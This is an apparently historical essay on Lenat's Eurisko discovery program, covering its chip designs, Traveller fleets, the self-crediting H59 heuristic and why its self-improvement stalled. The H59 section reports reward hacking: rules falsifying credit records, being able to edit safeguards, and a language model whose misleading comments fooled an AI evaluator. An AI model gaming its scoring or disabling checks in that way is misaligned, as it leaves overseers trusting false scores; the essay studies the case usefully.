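Eurisko quickly produced the junction diode and two standard kinds of transistor. Lenat and colleagues were not surprised, because they had chosen the components and operations so that well-known devices would be short expressions. To go further, they would have had to add many more equations and rules for when to use them. According to Lenat, Gibbons soon decided that they were working at too low a level.

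**Tiles.** They moved from charge carriers to conduction paths, and so considered only which regions of a device were connected and when. Their first idea was to ignore geometry altogether, but this allowed too many designs that nobody could build. They settled on a model in which a device was a block of equal-sized tiles. There were five kinds: n-doped silicon, p-doped silicon, undoped silicon (called "channel"), metal and insulator. The model had two main rules:

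- If a channel tile is between two n tiles, a high voltage on a metal tile directly above or below the channel connects the n tiles.
- If a channel tile is between two p tiles, a low voltage on the metal connects the p tiles.

If Eurisko found an interesting arrangement, Gibbons would look for a way to make it.

In the second experiment, Eurisko generated blocks of tiles without using heuristics, one every 0.9 seconds. Even a block of 3 × 3 × 3 tiles has billions of possible arrangements, and Eurisko found few useful designs in thousands of hours of running. The exception was the tiny flip-flop that resulted from Eurisko's faulty change to its own code, which works only on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

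At first, Lenat and colleagues couldn't see why Eurisko classified this device as a flip-flop. They worked it out using colored ceramic shower tiles, which they had bought to visualize the designs. The flip-flop used significantly fewer regions than a standard memory cell, but they concluded that it would not be cost-effective to mass-produce.

The third experiment used the same tiles, but about a hundred heuristics guided the search, including general ones from Eurisko's work in other fields. Eurisko took about 30 seconds to produce each device, but Lenat and colleagues reported that the share of valuable ones rose from one in 10,000 to one in 10. At those rates, it would find a valuable device every five minutes instead of every two and a half hours.

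The best results came from a heuristic for making structures more symmetric. Eurisko applied it to a standard gate, which has a channel between two n tiles and metal on one side of the channel. Six of the first twelve devices turned out to be valuable:

1. A gate with metal both above and below the channel. The n tiles are connected if either piece of metal is high, so the device computes OR.
2. The same device with p tiles. These are connected unless both pieces of metal are high, so it computes NAND.
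3. One piece of metal that controls two gates, one above it and one below.
4. A similar device with p tiles above the metal and n tiles below, which can be used to invert a signal.
5. A pair of n tiles and a pair of p tiles that share one channel, with metal above it.
6. The fifth device with another piece of metal below the channel.

Gibbons had already invented the fourth device independently, and it was the basis of his first high-rise chip. The sixth, which Lenat and colleagues called the JMOS cross, was the main discovery. It computes NAND and OR at the same time:

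| The two metal tiles | n tiles connected (OR) | p tiles connected (NAND) |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | No | Yes |
| One high, one low | Yes | Yes |
| Both high | Yes | No |

In the middle case, a current of electrons and a current of holes cross inside the same piece of silicon, which Lenat and colleagues found very unintuitive. A single cross has seven tiles, but neighboring crosses can share tiles, so in a large stack each cross needs on average only four: one each of metal, channel, n-doped silicon and p-doped silicon.

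The cross is Eurisko's strongest candidate for a useful invention outside a game. Gibbons, one of the people who judged it, was an expert on these devices and had not thought of it himself. But people had made the problem much easier by choosing the tile model after two other approaches had failed, and the cross was only a few steps from a standard gate. Lenat and colleagues didn't say who had written the symmetry heuristic. They also found several new devices by hand while working out how to describe the field to the program.

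### Were the chips made or used?

Gibbons fabricated the cross in his laboratory in April 1982, according to the paper he wrote with Lenat and Sutherland. The paper gives no measurements of how well the device worked. Lenat later wrote that the first device designed using the cross, and all the later ones, were extremely small and fast, but that the devices and their masks (the stencils that define the pattern of each layer) were hard to make. Eurisko's best designs also broke many of the standard layout rules, which guarantee that a circuit will work by being stricter than necessary.

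The cross became the building block for Eurisko's later designs, but there is no sign that anyone used it in a product. Gibbons, Giles and colleagues (1983), in *Circuit Simulation of Three-Dimensional Device in Beam-Recrystallized Polysilicon Films*, reviewed the Stanford group's stacked devices a year later and didn't mention the cross or Eurisko. This is weak evidence, since their abstract was only two pages long. They compared designs with a figure of merit:

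*F* = *y*^*M* / (*A* × *τ*)

Here *M* is the number of masking steps, *y* is the fraction of chips that survive each step, *A* is the area of a gate and *τ* is the signal delay through it. By this measure, the cross would have scored better for being small and fast, but worse if it needed more masking steps. Gibbons and colleagues concluded that stacked memory was generally more likely to be commercialized in the near term than stacked logic, which includes the cross.

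### How often Eurisko found a good device

The published hit rates for chip design are hard to reconcile:

| Search | Reported rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Without heuristics | Below one in a billion | Lenat and colleagues |
| Without heuristics | One in 10,000 | Lenat and colleagues |
| With heuristics | One in 10 | Lenat and colleagues |
| First devices from the symmetry heuristic | 6 of 12 | Lenat and colleagues |
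| "Plausible candidates" | One in 500 | Lenat |

The first figure can't be a count of devices examined. Examining a billion devices at 0.9 seconds each would take 250,000 hours, and the team reported only thousands. The last figure may be an average over a much longer period, since Lenat wrote that the chip runs took ten times as long as the fleet designs, which would put them at over 10,000 hours. If so, the rate fell sharply after the first dozen devices. Lenat may also have used different standards for what counted as interesting.

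Lenat also listed a few design rules from this work. One was to run the wires in alternate metal layers at right angles to each other. Another was that when designers fold a flat circuit into three dimensions, they should replace most pairs of gates that share a control with a single piece of metal between them. He didn't say whether Eurisko or people came up with these rules.

The two accounts conflict about who created at least one type of slot. According to Lenat and colleagues, Eurisko found that many heuristics tested whether the current task was a simulation and defined a slot called IfSimulating to hold this test. But Lenat listed IfSimulating among the 146 units he had added by hand for Traveller, before the chip work began. Eurisko may have proposed a slot that already existed, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

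### Simulated evolution

Lenat also used Eurisko to simulate the evolution of animals. The animals competed, and the fittest produced mutated offspring. Eurisko looked for patterns in the mutations that helped and used those patterns to guide later mutations.

Some of the resulting rules were very simple. If animals that improved through a change in one trait had usually also changed in another, Eurisko made the two traits more likely to mutate together. For example, it learned to combine a reduced ability to fight with greater sensitivity to nearby predators. With enough of these rules, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears.

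Lenat reported almost no progress when mutations were random and quite rapid progress when heuristics guided them. His summary gives no figures for either case. It also does not explain how Eurisko learned its first rules, since the program needed examples of improved animals and random mutation rarely produced any.

These results were evaluated only in the simulation. The comparison supports the modest claim that a program can learn which changes work well together and use that knowledge to search faster. Lenat suggested that something similar might happen in nature, but he called this a "radical hypothesis" and wrote that nobody knew whether it had any biological validity.

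### Go and invented games

For games in general, Lenat added concepts such as material, position and fairness, and strategies such as the feint, the pin and the trap. He took these from chess and bridge. They were of little use in Traveller or in tic-tac-toe, which has so few possible positions that it doesn't need strategy.

Go was a better test because the person who prepared the strategies didn't know its rules. Eurisko applied the general strategies to Go and found more specialized versions of them. Lenat considered this significant but admitted that the level of play "was never very high." He didn't describe any of the specialized strategies or say who Eurisko's opponents were, so it's hard to tell how much the strategies helped.

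Lenat also wanted Eurisko to invent games. It would make up a set of rules, simulate the game, and rate it on criteria such as whether it could have a surprise ending. The idea came from discussions between Lenat and Herbert Simon in 1977, and Ramano Rao programmed the first parts in the summer of 1981. Lenat described the work as current research and reported no games from it.

### What makes a field suitable

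In 1981, Lenat listed three requirements for heuristics to work in a field. The program must be able to gather data, similar heuristics must be useful in similar situations, and conditions must not change so quickly that a heuristic is out of date before it can be used. He gave stock prices as an example of a field that might fail the third requirement, even though the data are easy to record.

By 1983, Lenat had a longer list, based on his work with AM and Eurisko:

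- People should have explored the field as little as possible.
- The program must be able to carry out or simulate experiments.
- There should be too many possibilities for a person to search by hand, but good ones should not be too rare for heuristics to find.
- The field should have many kinds of objects and operations, related in many ways.
- Many heuristics should apply, and there should be no good algorithm that makes them unnecessary.
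- There must be ways to generate ideas, eliminate bad ones and evaluate the rest.
- The representation must suit the field, so that small changes often produce something meaningful.

He added that a field suited to finding new heuristics, rather than new concepts, should meet these criteria to an extreme degree. Ideally, it would be so new that it had no human experts, and any useful heuristic would be a discovery.

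Another reason for Lenat to avoid well-developed fields was that their good representations can make discovery look easier than it is. He thought AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little because the program already had the concept of a bag, a natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic operations.

A program that learns from a simulator can't discover anything the simulator leaves out. With a simulator based on Newton's physics, it might find Newton's laws or an equivalent, but it could never find Einstein's. The tile model ignored most of the details of fabrication, so Eurisko could find the cross with it but could not have learned from it that the cross would be hard to make.

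Lenat judged that Traveller and three-dimensional chips fit the criteria best, and these were also the fields where Eurisko had found both valuable concepts and useful heuristics. He called using the criteria to explain his results "an admittedly circular argument," since he had derived them from the same cases, and he wrote that only further work could test them.

Chip design provides a partial test. Lenat and his colleagues chose it in advance because it was new, had no experts and offered a huge number of possible designs, and Eurisko then produced the cross. But the criterion about representation is very hard to check before starting. Chip design failed to meet it when they described devices in terms of charge carriers, and met it once they switched to tiles. So a field's suitability depended partly on how much work people had already done to prepare it for the program.

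## Heuristics that exploited the scoring system

Eurisko evaluated its heuristics as well as its fleets and chips. It could test a fleet in a simulated battle, but it had to judge a heuristic by what it led to, so a heuristic's score depended partly on which discoveries Eurisko credited to it. One heuristic reached a nearly perfect score by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries.

### The rise of H59

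H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko created. According to Lenat, its Worth quickly rose to 999, one point below the maximum. He examined it with some excitement but couldn't work out what made it so valuable. After monitoring it, he found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers.

In Johnson's 1984 account, Lenat noticed during one run that a new heuristic's Worth kept rising. The heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots, but did nothing useful. Johnson doesn't give the heuristic's name, its final score or Lenat's solution.

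The two versions differ less than they seem to, because the concepts Johnson wrote of and the conjectures Lenat wrote of were both units in Eurisko. In Lenat's log of March 20, 1981, for example, H1 produced a conjecture called Conjec-1, which Eurisko later selected for study like any other unit. The versions differ more in timing. A rule that searches the pool can get credit for discoveries made before it existed, while a rule that acts on each new conjecture cannot. Johnson also left it unclear whether the heuristic replaced the real creator's name or added its own. Lenat's version is probably more reliable on both points, since he had watched the rule run, but he did not print its code or explain how Eurisko had produced it.

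### Credit by name

Eurisko tracked credit by storing the name of the person or heuristic that created a unit in the unit's MyCreator slot. Johnson reported that all these slots contained Lenat's name when the Traveller experiments began, and that more and more heuristics' names appeared as Eurisko ran.

Tasks had a similar CreditTo entry, which could list several rules. In the March 20 log, one task to specialize H1 credits both H1, which had proposed the specialization, and H3, which had chosen the slot to change. Sharing credit made sense because a discovery often took more than one rule, but it also meant that an extra name on the list was not unusual.

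The rules wrote these entries themselves. A March 29 log in SAILDART (1981), an archive of old Stanford computer files, includes part of H1's code. The code in the ThenAddToAgenda slot creates a task and writes "CreditTo H1" into it. Eurisko could edit this slot like any other. In the same run, it made a variant of H1 by changing "H1" to "H1-1" in another slot's formula for a new conjecture's Worth. So even an ordinary mutation could change which rule's name appeared in code that set scores.

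Lenat did not publish the formula for updating a heuristic's Worth, but an invented example shows how a heuristic could raise its score by adding its name to others' discoveries. Suppose heuristics A, B and C all start at 500. Every heuristic listed as a discoverer of a conjecture gains 20 points if the conjecture is valuable and loses 20 if it is worthless. A and B each make ten conjectures per round. C makes none, but adds its name to all the valuable ones.

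| Heuristic | Each round | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes 3 valuable and 7 worthless conjectures | 500 | 420 | 260 |
| B | Makes 5 valuable and 5 worthless conjectures | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| C | Adds its name to the 8 valuable conjectures | 500 | 660 | 980 |

C ends up with by far the highest score without discovering anything. If the heuristics on a list had to share the 20 points, C's score would rise more slowly, but A and B would lose points to it. The scores after one round would be 390, 450 and 580.

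C also avoids the penalties, and H2 would not delete it, because H2 deleted only units with a low Worth and no useful products. H59 added its name only to conjectures with a high Worth, so the records would have contained no failures to count against it.

Worth influenced which rules Eurisko ran and how soon it acted on their suggestions. Lenat also chose the four learned heuristics with the highest Worth for a test, so a rule like H59 could have taken one of those places.

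### The protected code

Deleting H59 would not have solved the problem, because Eurisko could have produced another rule that did the same thing. Lenat found this kind of exploit particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add.

If Lenat had added a check that compared each list of discoverers with a record of which heuristics had run, heuristics could have edited both the check and the record. Eurisko could break a check without understanding it, as it did with the test for the edge of the grid in the chip-design work. If a mutation disabled the credit check, heuristics with false credit would score better than before, so the scoring system would reward the damage. A second check to protect the first could be edited or broken in the same way.

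Lenat's solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He didn't list what it contained, but to stop H59, it would have had to control how Eurisko recorded discoverers or how it turned those records into scores.

This meant giving up part of the original plan, in which Eurisko could revise even its own control code. The protection could stop a rule from falsifying the record, but not from earning a high score with conjectures that Eurisko overrated. Lenat did not report whether any later rule did this. He also did not report that a rule had ever disabled a safeguard, though he argued that rules would be able to.

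Lenat caught H59 because he investigated its score of 999. A rule that did some useful work and took a little extra credit would have been much harder to notice.

### Rules that deleted or triggered themselves

Lenat described another bug as even stranger than H59. In what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment," Eurisko produced a heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and recommended eliminating them. The new heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko chose it as one of the first to delete, which ended the problem.

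Richard Forsyth, quoted on Ralph Kenyon's website, gave a neater version in which Eurisko found that human rules tended to be better than its own, and this rule was the very first it erased. Lenat gave no such reason and wrote only that it was "one of the first," so Eurisko may have deleted a few other heuristics before it.

Forsyth's reason is plausible, since only 2 of the 298 heuristics in the first run of Lenat's specialization experiment were potentially useful. Deleting all 298 would have been right in almost every case, but it would also have removed those two. The order of deletion also depended on luck. If Eurisko had checked 300 machine-made heuristics in random order, it would on average have deleted about half of the others before reaching the rule that caused the deletions.

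Other faulty heuristics wasted time. Johnson wrote that some "mutant" heuristics did little more than keep triggering themselves. For example, a rule might respond to any unexplored concept by creating a variant of it, which is also unexplored and so triggers the rule again.

Eurisko could detect some of these loops because they ran for an unusually long time. That check would probably not have caught H59, which only had to add a name to a list.

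### Loopholes that Lenat wanted

Eurisko's Traveller fleets also exploited the game's rules, for example by carrying just enough extra crew to absorb a hit, but Lenat welcomed this. When he divided credit for the win between himself and the program, he counted the loopholes as Eurisko's innovations.

The simulator applied the same rules as the tournament, so a fleet that won simulated battles because of an odd rule could win at Origins for the same reason, and winning was the aim. The fleets also looked strong to opponents who had nothing to do with Eurisko. Lenat meant a heuristic's Worth to measure its usefulness, but H59 raised its own Worth without being useful, and it stopped looking valuable as soon as he understood how it worked.

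The tournament's organizers were in a position more like Lenat's with H59. The fleets followed the rules but were not the kind the organizers wanted, so they changed the rules. Whether a result counts as an exploit depends on what the test's designers were trying to achieve.

The tiny flip-flop from the chip-design work falls in between. It passed only because Eurisko had altered the program that judged its designs, but it had some value of its own, since it would work on a Möbius strip.

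### Selection without intent

Johnson wrote that the heuristic had, in effect, learned how to cheat, but the behavior he and Lenat described can be explained without any intention to deceive. Eurisko produced many new rules and favored those with a high Worth. A rule that put its name on valuable conjectures would gain Worth without any information about Lenat or the purpose of Worth, whether the rule came from a random change or another heuristic's suggestion.

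Many other systems have behaved similarly. Getting a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure is called reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that it is not specific to any one algorithm because similar exploits recur across different optimization methods. Programs have extra opportunities for reward hacking because they can interact with the computer system that evaluates them. In one recent case, a language model wrote code with misleading comments, and an AI evaluator judged the comments instead of the code. Eurisko made a similar mistake when it relied on the names attached to a conjecture.

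Lenat treated H59 as an example of a general type of problem, but it is the only case he described, so we can learn little from it about how common such rules were in Eurisko.

### Eurisko as an evaluator problem

Two papers from 2026 treat evaluation as Eurisko's central weakness. One of them, Cao and Yang's *Beyond Fixed Representations*, discusses what they call the verifier gap, the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value may only become clear later. They consider Eurisko an early attempt at an evaluator that could extend itself, because its heuristics could revise the rules for judging what was worth pursuing. But some heuristics, they write, behaved like parasites, "capturing the very criterion that scored them."

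Cao and Yang also use the case as a warning about surrogate verifiers, which are quick estimates that stand in for slow or expensive tests. For example, it can take years to find out whether a drug works, so a system that designs drugs needs an earlier sign of success. But a system rewarded for satisfying the estimate will find ways to do so without achieving the real goal, as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristics did. Cao and Yang recommend correcting the estimate whenever real outcomes arrive.

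This remedy alone would not have caught H59. The conjectures it added its name to may have deserved their scores. The error was in the list of discoverers, so H59 would have kept its high score even if Eurisko had scored every conjecture correctly.

Another of their proposals would have worked better. They suggest keeping a new concept only if it makes tasks easier or newly possible, or if removing it harms performance. If Lenat had removed H59, Eurisko could still have made the same conjectures. But this test would have been slow, since Eurisko would have had to repeat long runs without each of its many heuristics in turn.

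Cao and Yang want future systems to revise their standards as they invent new concepts, while Lenat stopped H59 by preventing Eurisko from modifying some of its code. The two approaches are compatible if the protected code only records which rule did what, and the system can still change how it judges the results.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, puts more emphasis on the user. It follows a 1987 work by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber in arguing that Eurisko depended on a person to interpret its results and remove unproductive heuristics, and that it had no truly autonomous way to assign credit. Eurisko did assign credit automatically, but H59 supports the survey's point about the user, because Lenat, not the program, discovered that this heuristic was worthless despite having one of the highest ratings.

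## Why the self-improvement did not keep going

Protecting part of the code dealt with rules like H59 but didn't give Eurisko a steady supply of better rules. Lenat had expected discoveries in a field to slow down until the program found new heuristics, and then to pick up again. The published results show the slowdown more clearly than the recovery.

### Signs that progress ran down

The most important sign is that Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, although Lenat had built it to find heuristics of that kind.

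The search for rules and slots also left less time for finding concepts. It took about a quarter of Eurisko's time in mathematics, so the program had to find concepts a third faster during the rest to find as many as it would have without the search. Lenat had counted AM's useful concepts early and late in a run, but he published no such comparison for Eurisko, so we can't tell whether the new rules made up for the time spent finding them.

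In Traveller, Eurisko ran out of things to try within days, and it merged the shrinking Traveller agenda back into its agenda for games in general. Lenat wanted the general agenda to inherit some of the Traveller agenda's values, heuristics and open problems, but in practice it inherited only the tasks. An empty agenda is weaker evidence of failure here than in mathematics, since a program may run out of ideas because it has already found a very good fleet. Still, Eurisko had something new to do in 1982 because the tournament rules changed, not because of a discovery of its own.

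Many of Eurisko's new concepts turned out to be equivalent to old ones. To catch duplicates, Eurisko compared the slots that defined each concept. If a definition was a list of tests joined by AND, Eurisko ignored their order. If it was a procedure, Eurisko could run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the answers. Lenat reported that this worked well enough, though it didn't solve the general problem. Duplicates weren't always a waste. AM, for example, had given multiplication a high worth after reaching it by several routes. But a program that keeps arriving at concepts it already has is probably searching a small area.

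Eurisko also could not fall back on its most general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them. These were heuristics like any others, but few ever produced a useful result, and their Worth fell. Lenat found it usually more efficient to give the program a specific heuristic for a new situation.

### A vocabulary that has to keep growing

In 1976 Lenat blamed AM's decline on a lack of heuristics, but by 1983 he and Brown considered representation more important. They asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts AM discovered, and their answer depended on the relationship between form and content.

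AM changed only the form of a definition, and the results often made sense because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics. Lenat credited this to John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, and Alonzo Church, whose mathematical work Lisp drew on. On this view, Lisp already contained part of the meaning of AM's discoveries, and AM could find it only while its definitions stayed short.

Lenat listed four ways to help a program whose definitions had grown too long:

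- new operations for combining and changing definitions, which he thought would rarely turn up
- new heuristics to guide the existing operations, which was Eurisko's original purpose
- a new set of slots or programming primitives, so that the definitions became short again
- a human expert who worked alongside the program

Lenat considered the last two the most powerful. But fields like Traveller fleet design had no experts to ask, which left the third. That remedy had already worked for heuristics, when he cut the average piece of code in a slot from 60 lines to 3. He acknowledged that the computer scientist Saul Amarel had predicted both the problem and the solution in 1968.

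New slots help only for a while, though. As the program builds concepts out of other concepts, the definitions grow again, and the old slots may not suit a new field. For self-improvement to continue, the program therefore has to keep extending its own vocabulary of slots. The 1983 version of Lenat and Brown's paper, quoted in the blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023), describes this as their current research. They wanted Eurisko to add slots automatically as it uncovered new fields, so that its representation stayed natural.

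Eurisko had begun to revise its own representation when it split the overloaded Parts slot during the chip work. But the rule behind that change responded only to a slot with too many entries. Lenat's plans for future research included rules to monitor how well the representation matched the operations that changed it. Without them, Eurisko had no general way to tell that its mutations had stopped making sense.

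The results in mathematics do not fit this explanation well. Lisp suited mathematics better than any other field, and Eurisko added seven useful types of slot there, yet it found no powerful mathematical heuristics. Lenat suggested that his own representation was too rigid and that mathematicians had already explored the field thoroughly, but only the first reason supports the explanation. He also wrote that once the representation fits the field well, the lack of new heuristics again appears to be the main problem. So a good representation may be necessary for progress but not sufficient.

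### Haase's closure condition

Ken Haase, of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, studied the reports on AM and Eurisko, talked with Lenat, and spent some hours using Eurisko at Xerox PARC. He then rebuilt the design as a program called Cyrano, whose first version reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. In 1986 Haase concluded that Lenat and Brown's analysis was correct but incomplete. He argued that a good fit between form and meaning makes the first round of changes productive, but that the program also has to preserve that fit in later rounds, when it works on concepts it invented itself.

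Later rounds matter because they offer far more combinations than the first. AM started with 115 concepts, so an operation that combines two of them has 115 × 115, or 13,225, possible pairs of inputs. If the program can also use the results as inputs, the second round has about 178 million. If it can't, it has nothing left to combine after the first round. Most of the results would be worthless, so the program needs heuristics to choose among them. Haase noted that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting definitions, and the operation for finding divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He thought AM's more important achievement was to define numbers and primes, which gave it new things to study.

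Haase's closure condition is that whatever forms new concepts must be able to take those concepts as inputs. One of AM's heuristics satisfies this condition. When some, but not most, examples of one class also belong to another, the heuristic defines a new class of the things that belong to both. Because the result is also a class, the same heuristic can later compare it with a third class.

AM's Canonize operation, which produced numbers, fails the condition. It starts with a strict relation *p* and a looser relation *r*, and looks for a function *f* such that

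*r*(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *p*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true.

When AM derived numbers, *p* was equality, *r* was sameness of length, and *f* turned lists such as (A B C) and (D E F) into (T T T).

AM used Canonize only this once, and Haase argued that it could not have used it again. Lists can be grouped into classes by length, such as the class of lists with three elements. AM never created a concept for any of these classes, only a token for each, such as (T T T). Lenat connected the tokens to the classes when he named the tokens "Numbers." Part of the meaning of AM's most important discovery therefore came from the person reading the output.

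The other fault was internal to Canonize, which could recognize only a handful of relations, those that came from simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering elements. The bags of T's that its first success produced have almost no structure to change in these ways. If AM had gone on to consider the relation "leaves the same remainder when divided by 5," under which 7 and 12 are equivalent, the formula above would still have had a solution, since *f* can convert each number to its remainder. But Canonize could not have found it, because the relation comes from arithmetic and not from rearranging a list.

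Haase gave Cyrano a replacement that used a relation to define the classes themselves, such as the class of all five-element lists, and stored them in the same form as every other concept. Operations on the original objects carried over to the classes, so joining two lists became adding two numbers. Cyrano also tried each relation on a random sample and rejected it if the resulting classes overlapped too much to distinguish anything. Haase expected this version to discover arithmetic with remainders, and perhaps fractions and vectors.

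In 1987 he was still waiting for Cyrano to get that far. He had shown convincingly why one of AM's operations could not be used again, but not that a program without this fault would keep making discoveries. He also didn't claim that closure was enough. Most of the concepts such a program can reach are dead ends, and the heuristics that avoid them in one field may not work in the next. He thought closure keeps a discovery program running, but that the program also needs rules that revise its heuristics if it is to keep succeeding.

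Eurisko's rules met the closure condition in form, because a new heuristic was a unit that other heuristics could examine and change. But in the first run of Lenat's specialization experiment, nearly all the new heuristics either never fired or did the same thing as the original less often. A rule that never fires leaves no record of results, and H1, for example, needed such a record to decide what to specialize. Eurisko could take these rules as inputs but could learn little from them.

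### From Eurisko to Cyc

Lenat later moved away from the idea that representation was the main limit. In a 1987 paper quoted in Dietterich's *Lenat's AM program* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford wrote that the ultimate limitation had been the program's need for "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine." They had expected the limit to be processor time and had hoped it would be the need to learn new representations.

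Eurisko's attempts to model its users gave an early hint of this. If someone typed a certain command while the program was starting up, Eurisko concluded that the person was impatient and had used other computers. It formed simple models of new users, but Lenat reported that it learned very little. This didn't surprise him, since the program had no deep model of how people behave with computers.

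In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from about 1987, Lenat applied the same reasoning to machine learning in general. People often say that the more you know, the more you can learn. He pointed out the reverse, that a program that starts with very little knowledge can't learn much if it is cut off from the world.

Analogy was Lenat's main example of how knowledge might help. Nine concepts can be paired in only 36 ways, and there is a negligible chance that any of these pairs gives a new and useful analogy. Half a million concepts can be paired in about 125 billion ways. Most of those pairs would be useless too, so Lenat planned to divide analogies into a thousand or more types and write heuristics for each.

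He also reported a small trial in which his group took about four hours to enter a set of concepts about medical professions, then only nine minutes to enter the corresponding concepts for education. The second set was faster because they could copy and edit the first, changing patients to students, for instance. This is evidence that existing knowledge can help people add more knowledge faster, but not that a program with more knowledge makes more discoveries.

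Cyc was meant to supply the knowledge. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes how people would write facts about the world as logical statements, which a computer would combine to reach conclusions. Lenat estimated that the first stage would take a decade and about 250 person-years. After that, he said, there would be time "to return to learning and discovery."

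*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes Cyc as originally intended to be a knowledge assistant to Eurisko's discovery engine. In his talk, Lenat said Eurisko would prompt a person who entered a medical rule to explain every unfamiliar term. It could then use general knowledge to suggest how the rule might fail, for example because the patient lied to the doctor. This was a plan for making expert rules less brittle, and he didn't report a run in which Eurisko used Cyc to discover new concepts.

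It is unclear whether anyone ever joined the two in that way. The applications that became public were different. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company Lucid was selling the use of Cyc's knowledge. Lucid had worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies, and Cyc could give the chain of reasoning behind each choice.

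By 2025 Cyc had grown far beyond the original plan. It had about 30 million assertions and had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, according to a history by Yuxi Liu quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually learn by reading and by running its own scientific experiments, but according to Liu the breakthrough never came. In *Cyc*, Liu judged that the project had failed, that there was still no evidence of general intelligence, and that the secrecy of Cycorp, the company behind it, had made the situation worse.

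This counts against Lenat's forecasts more than against his explanation of why Eurisko stalled. To test the explanation, someone would have to give a discovery program general knowledge and see whether it did better. Eurisko itself provides some evidence against the explanation, however, because Lenat thought in 1983 that a lack of common sense had helped the program in Traveller. If a lack of general knowledge was the ultimate limit, it is odd that one of Eurisko's best results came in a field where he thought such knowledge got in the way. He could reply that this advantage applied only to an artificial world whose rules fit in a few booklets, and that Eurisko soon ran out of things to do there.

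### Telling the explanations apart

Dietterich complained that nobody had tested any of Lenat's three explanations for AM's success (heuristics, representation and general knowledge), so researchers still didn't understand it more than ten years later. He proposed a simpler explanation, that AM's ways of creating concepts may have generated a space so dense in interesting mathematics that almost any search would have succeeded.

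Dietterich's evidence was a program by Weimin Shen at Carnegie Mellon University. The program applied a set of operators by brute force, without altering the internal code of its starting concepts, and found addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and several other operations. An experiment by Lenat also fits Dietterich's account. When AM chose every other task at random, discoveries took only about twice as long. But Dietterich's list of Shen's results doesn't include primes, and AM reached numbers by altering the code for equality, the kind of mutation Dietterich considered unimportant. His account also doesn't extend to chip design, where heuristics reportedly made a very large difference.

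Dietterich and Lenat disagreed less about representation than Dietterich suggested when he presented his hypothesis as contradicting all of Lenat's. Lenat had also called the density of useful concepts crucial, but he thought it depended on both the operations and the representation, while Dietterich thought the operations were enough.

The other explanations are largely compatible. A program could need short definitions, outputs it can build on, heuristics suited to the field and plenty of background knowledge, and stall for lack of any one of them. They conflict only as claims about which shortage came first or mattered most. Experiments on AM or Eurisko that change one thing at a time could help to settle this:

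| Change | Result that would support the explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks and heuristics at random | The program makes the same discoveries, only somewhat more slowly | Dense space (Dietterich) |
| Add a few dozen heuristics for number theory | The hit rate returns to about its early level | Missing heuristics (Lenat, 1976) |
| Rewrite the long definitions from late in a run as short ones | The hit rate recovers without new heuristics | Poor fit (Lenat and Brown) |
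| Replace Canonize with Cyrano's version | The program uses it again on numbers and builds on the results | Lack of closure (Haase) |
| Add a large stock of concepts from unrelated fields | The program finds useful analogies and new heuristics | Lack of general knowledge (Lenat, 1987) |

Lenat came closest to the second experiment when he added single heuristics to AM, but this barely raised the hit rate. The recovered files may make some of the other experiments possible, since *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code looks like it might be complete.

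Even then, the third experiment would be hard to interpret. To shorten a half-page definition, someone has to decide which parts to name separately, and a mathematician would choose the ones that had proved useful. If the hit rate then recovered, the cause could be the shorter code or the mathematical knowledge used to shorten it. A fairer version would use a mechanical rule, such as naming any piece of code that appears in several definitions.

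## How much Eurisko did by itself, and what can be checked

Some of Eurisko's successes may have come from Lenat himself, because he decided how to describe each field, reviewed the runs and chose which rules to keep. He didn't release the code, so for 40 years outsiders had to rely almost entirely on his own account.

### Lenat's share of the tournament win

In his 1983 paper, Lenat wrote that Eurisko had designed the winning fleet, but a few pages later he claimed about 60% of the credit for himself. A year later, Johnson wrote that Eurisko had followed principles it discovered itself, "with some help from its inventor." Someone who had read only Johnson would probably guess that Lenat's share was well under half.

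Lenat gave the 60/40 split right after describing how he deleted and rewarded rules each morning, and he presented it as a consequence of that work. By his account, every new idea for a ship or a design rule came from Eurisko. The program also identified most of these ideas as important, and he spotted the value of the others. He also said he occasionally noticed errors in the rules that Eurisko would have corrected by itself, but only after wasting "inordinate amounts of time." These were his reasons for saying that neither could have won alone.

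If the program had all the ideas, Lenat's 60% seems like a lot of credit for reviewing them. If the figure leaves out the 146 units and the starting fleet, his total share was even larger. He didn't explain how he arrived at the 60%, so it is best read as a rough claim that he did more than half.

The reviews could have had a large effect even if each one was short. One review for every 12 hours of machine time comes to about 108 reviews over 1,300 hours, with an average of roughly 90 battles between consecutive reviews. If Lenat judged ten rules at each review, he made over a thousand decisions. Picking one ship design out of 10⁵⁰ takes only about 166 yes-or-no decisions, so his could in principle have determined the design of a ship. But he was judging rules, not ships, and many of his decisions probably just removed obvious errors.

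Lenat rewarded the rules he understood and liked, which may have favored rules that made sense to a person. This could have hurt as well as helped, since he thought Eurisko did well in Traveller partly because it had few preconceptions.

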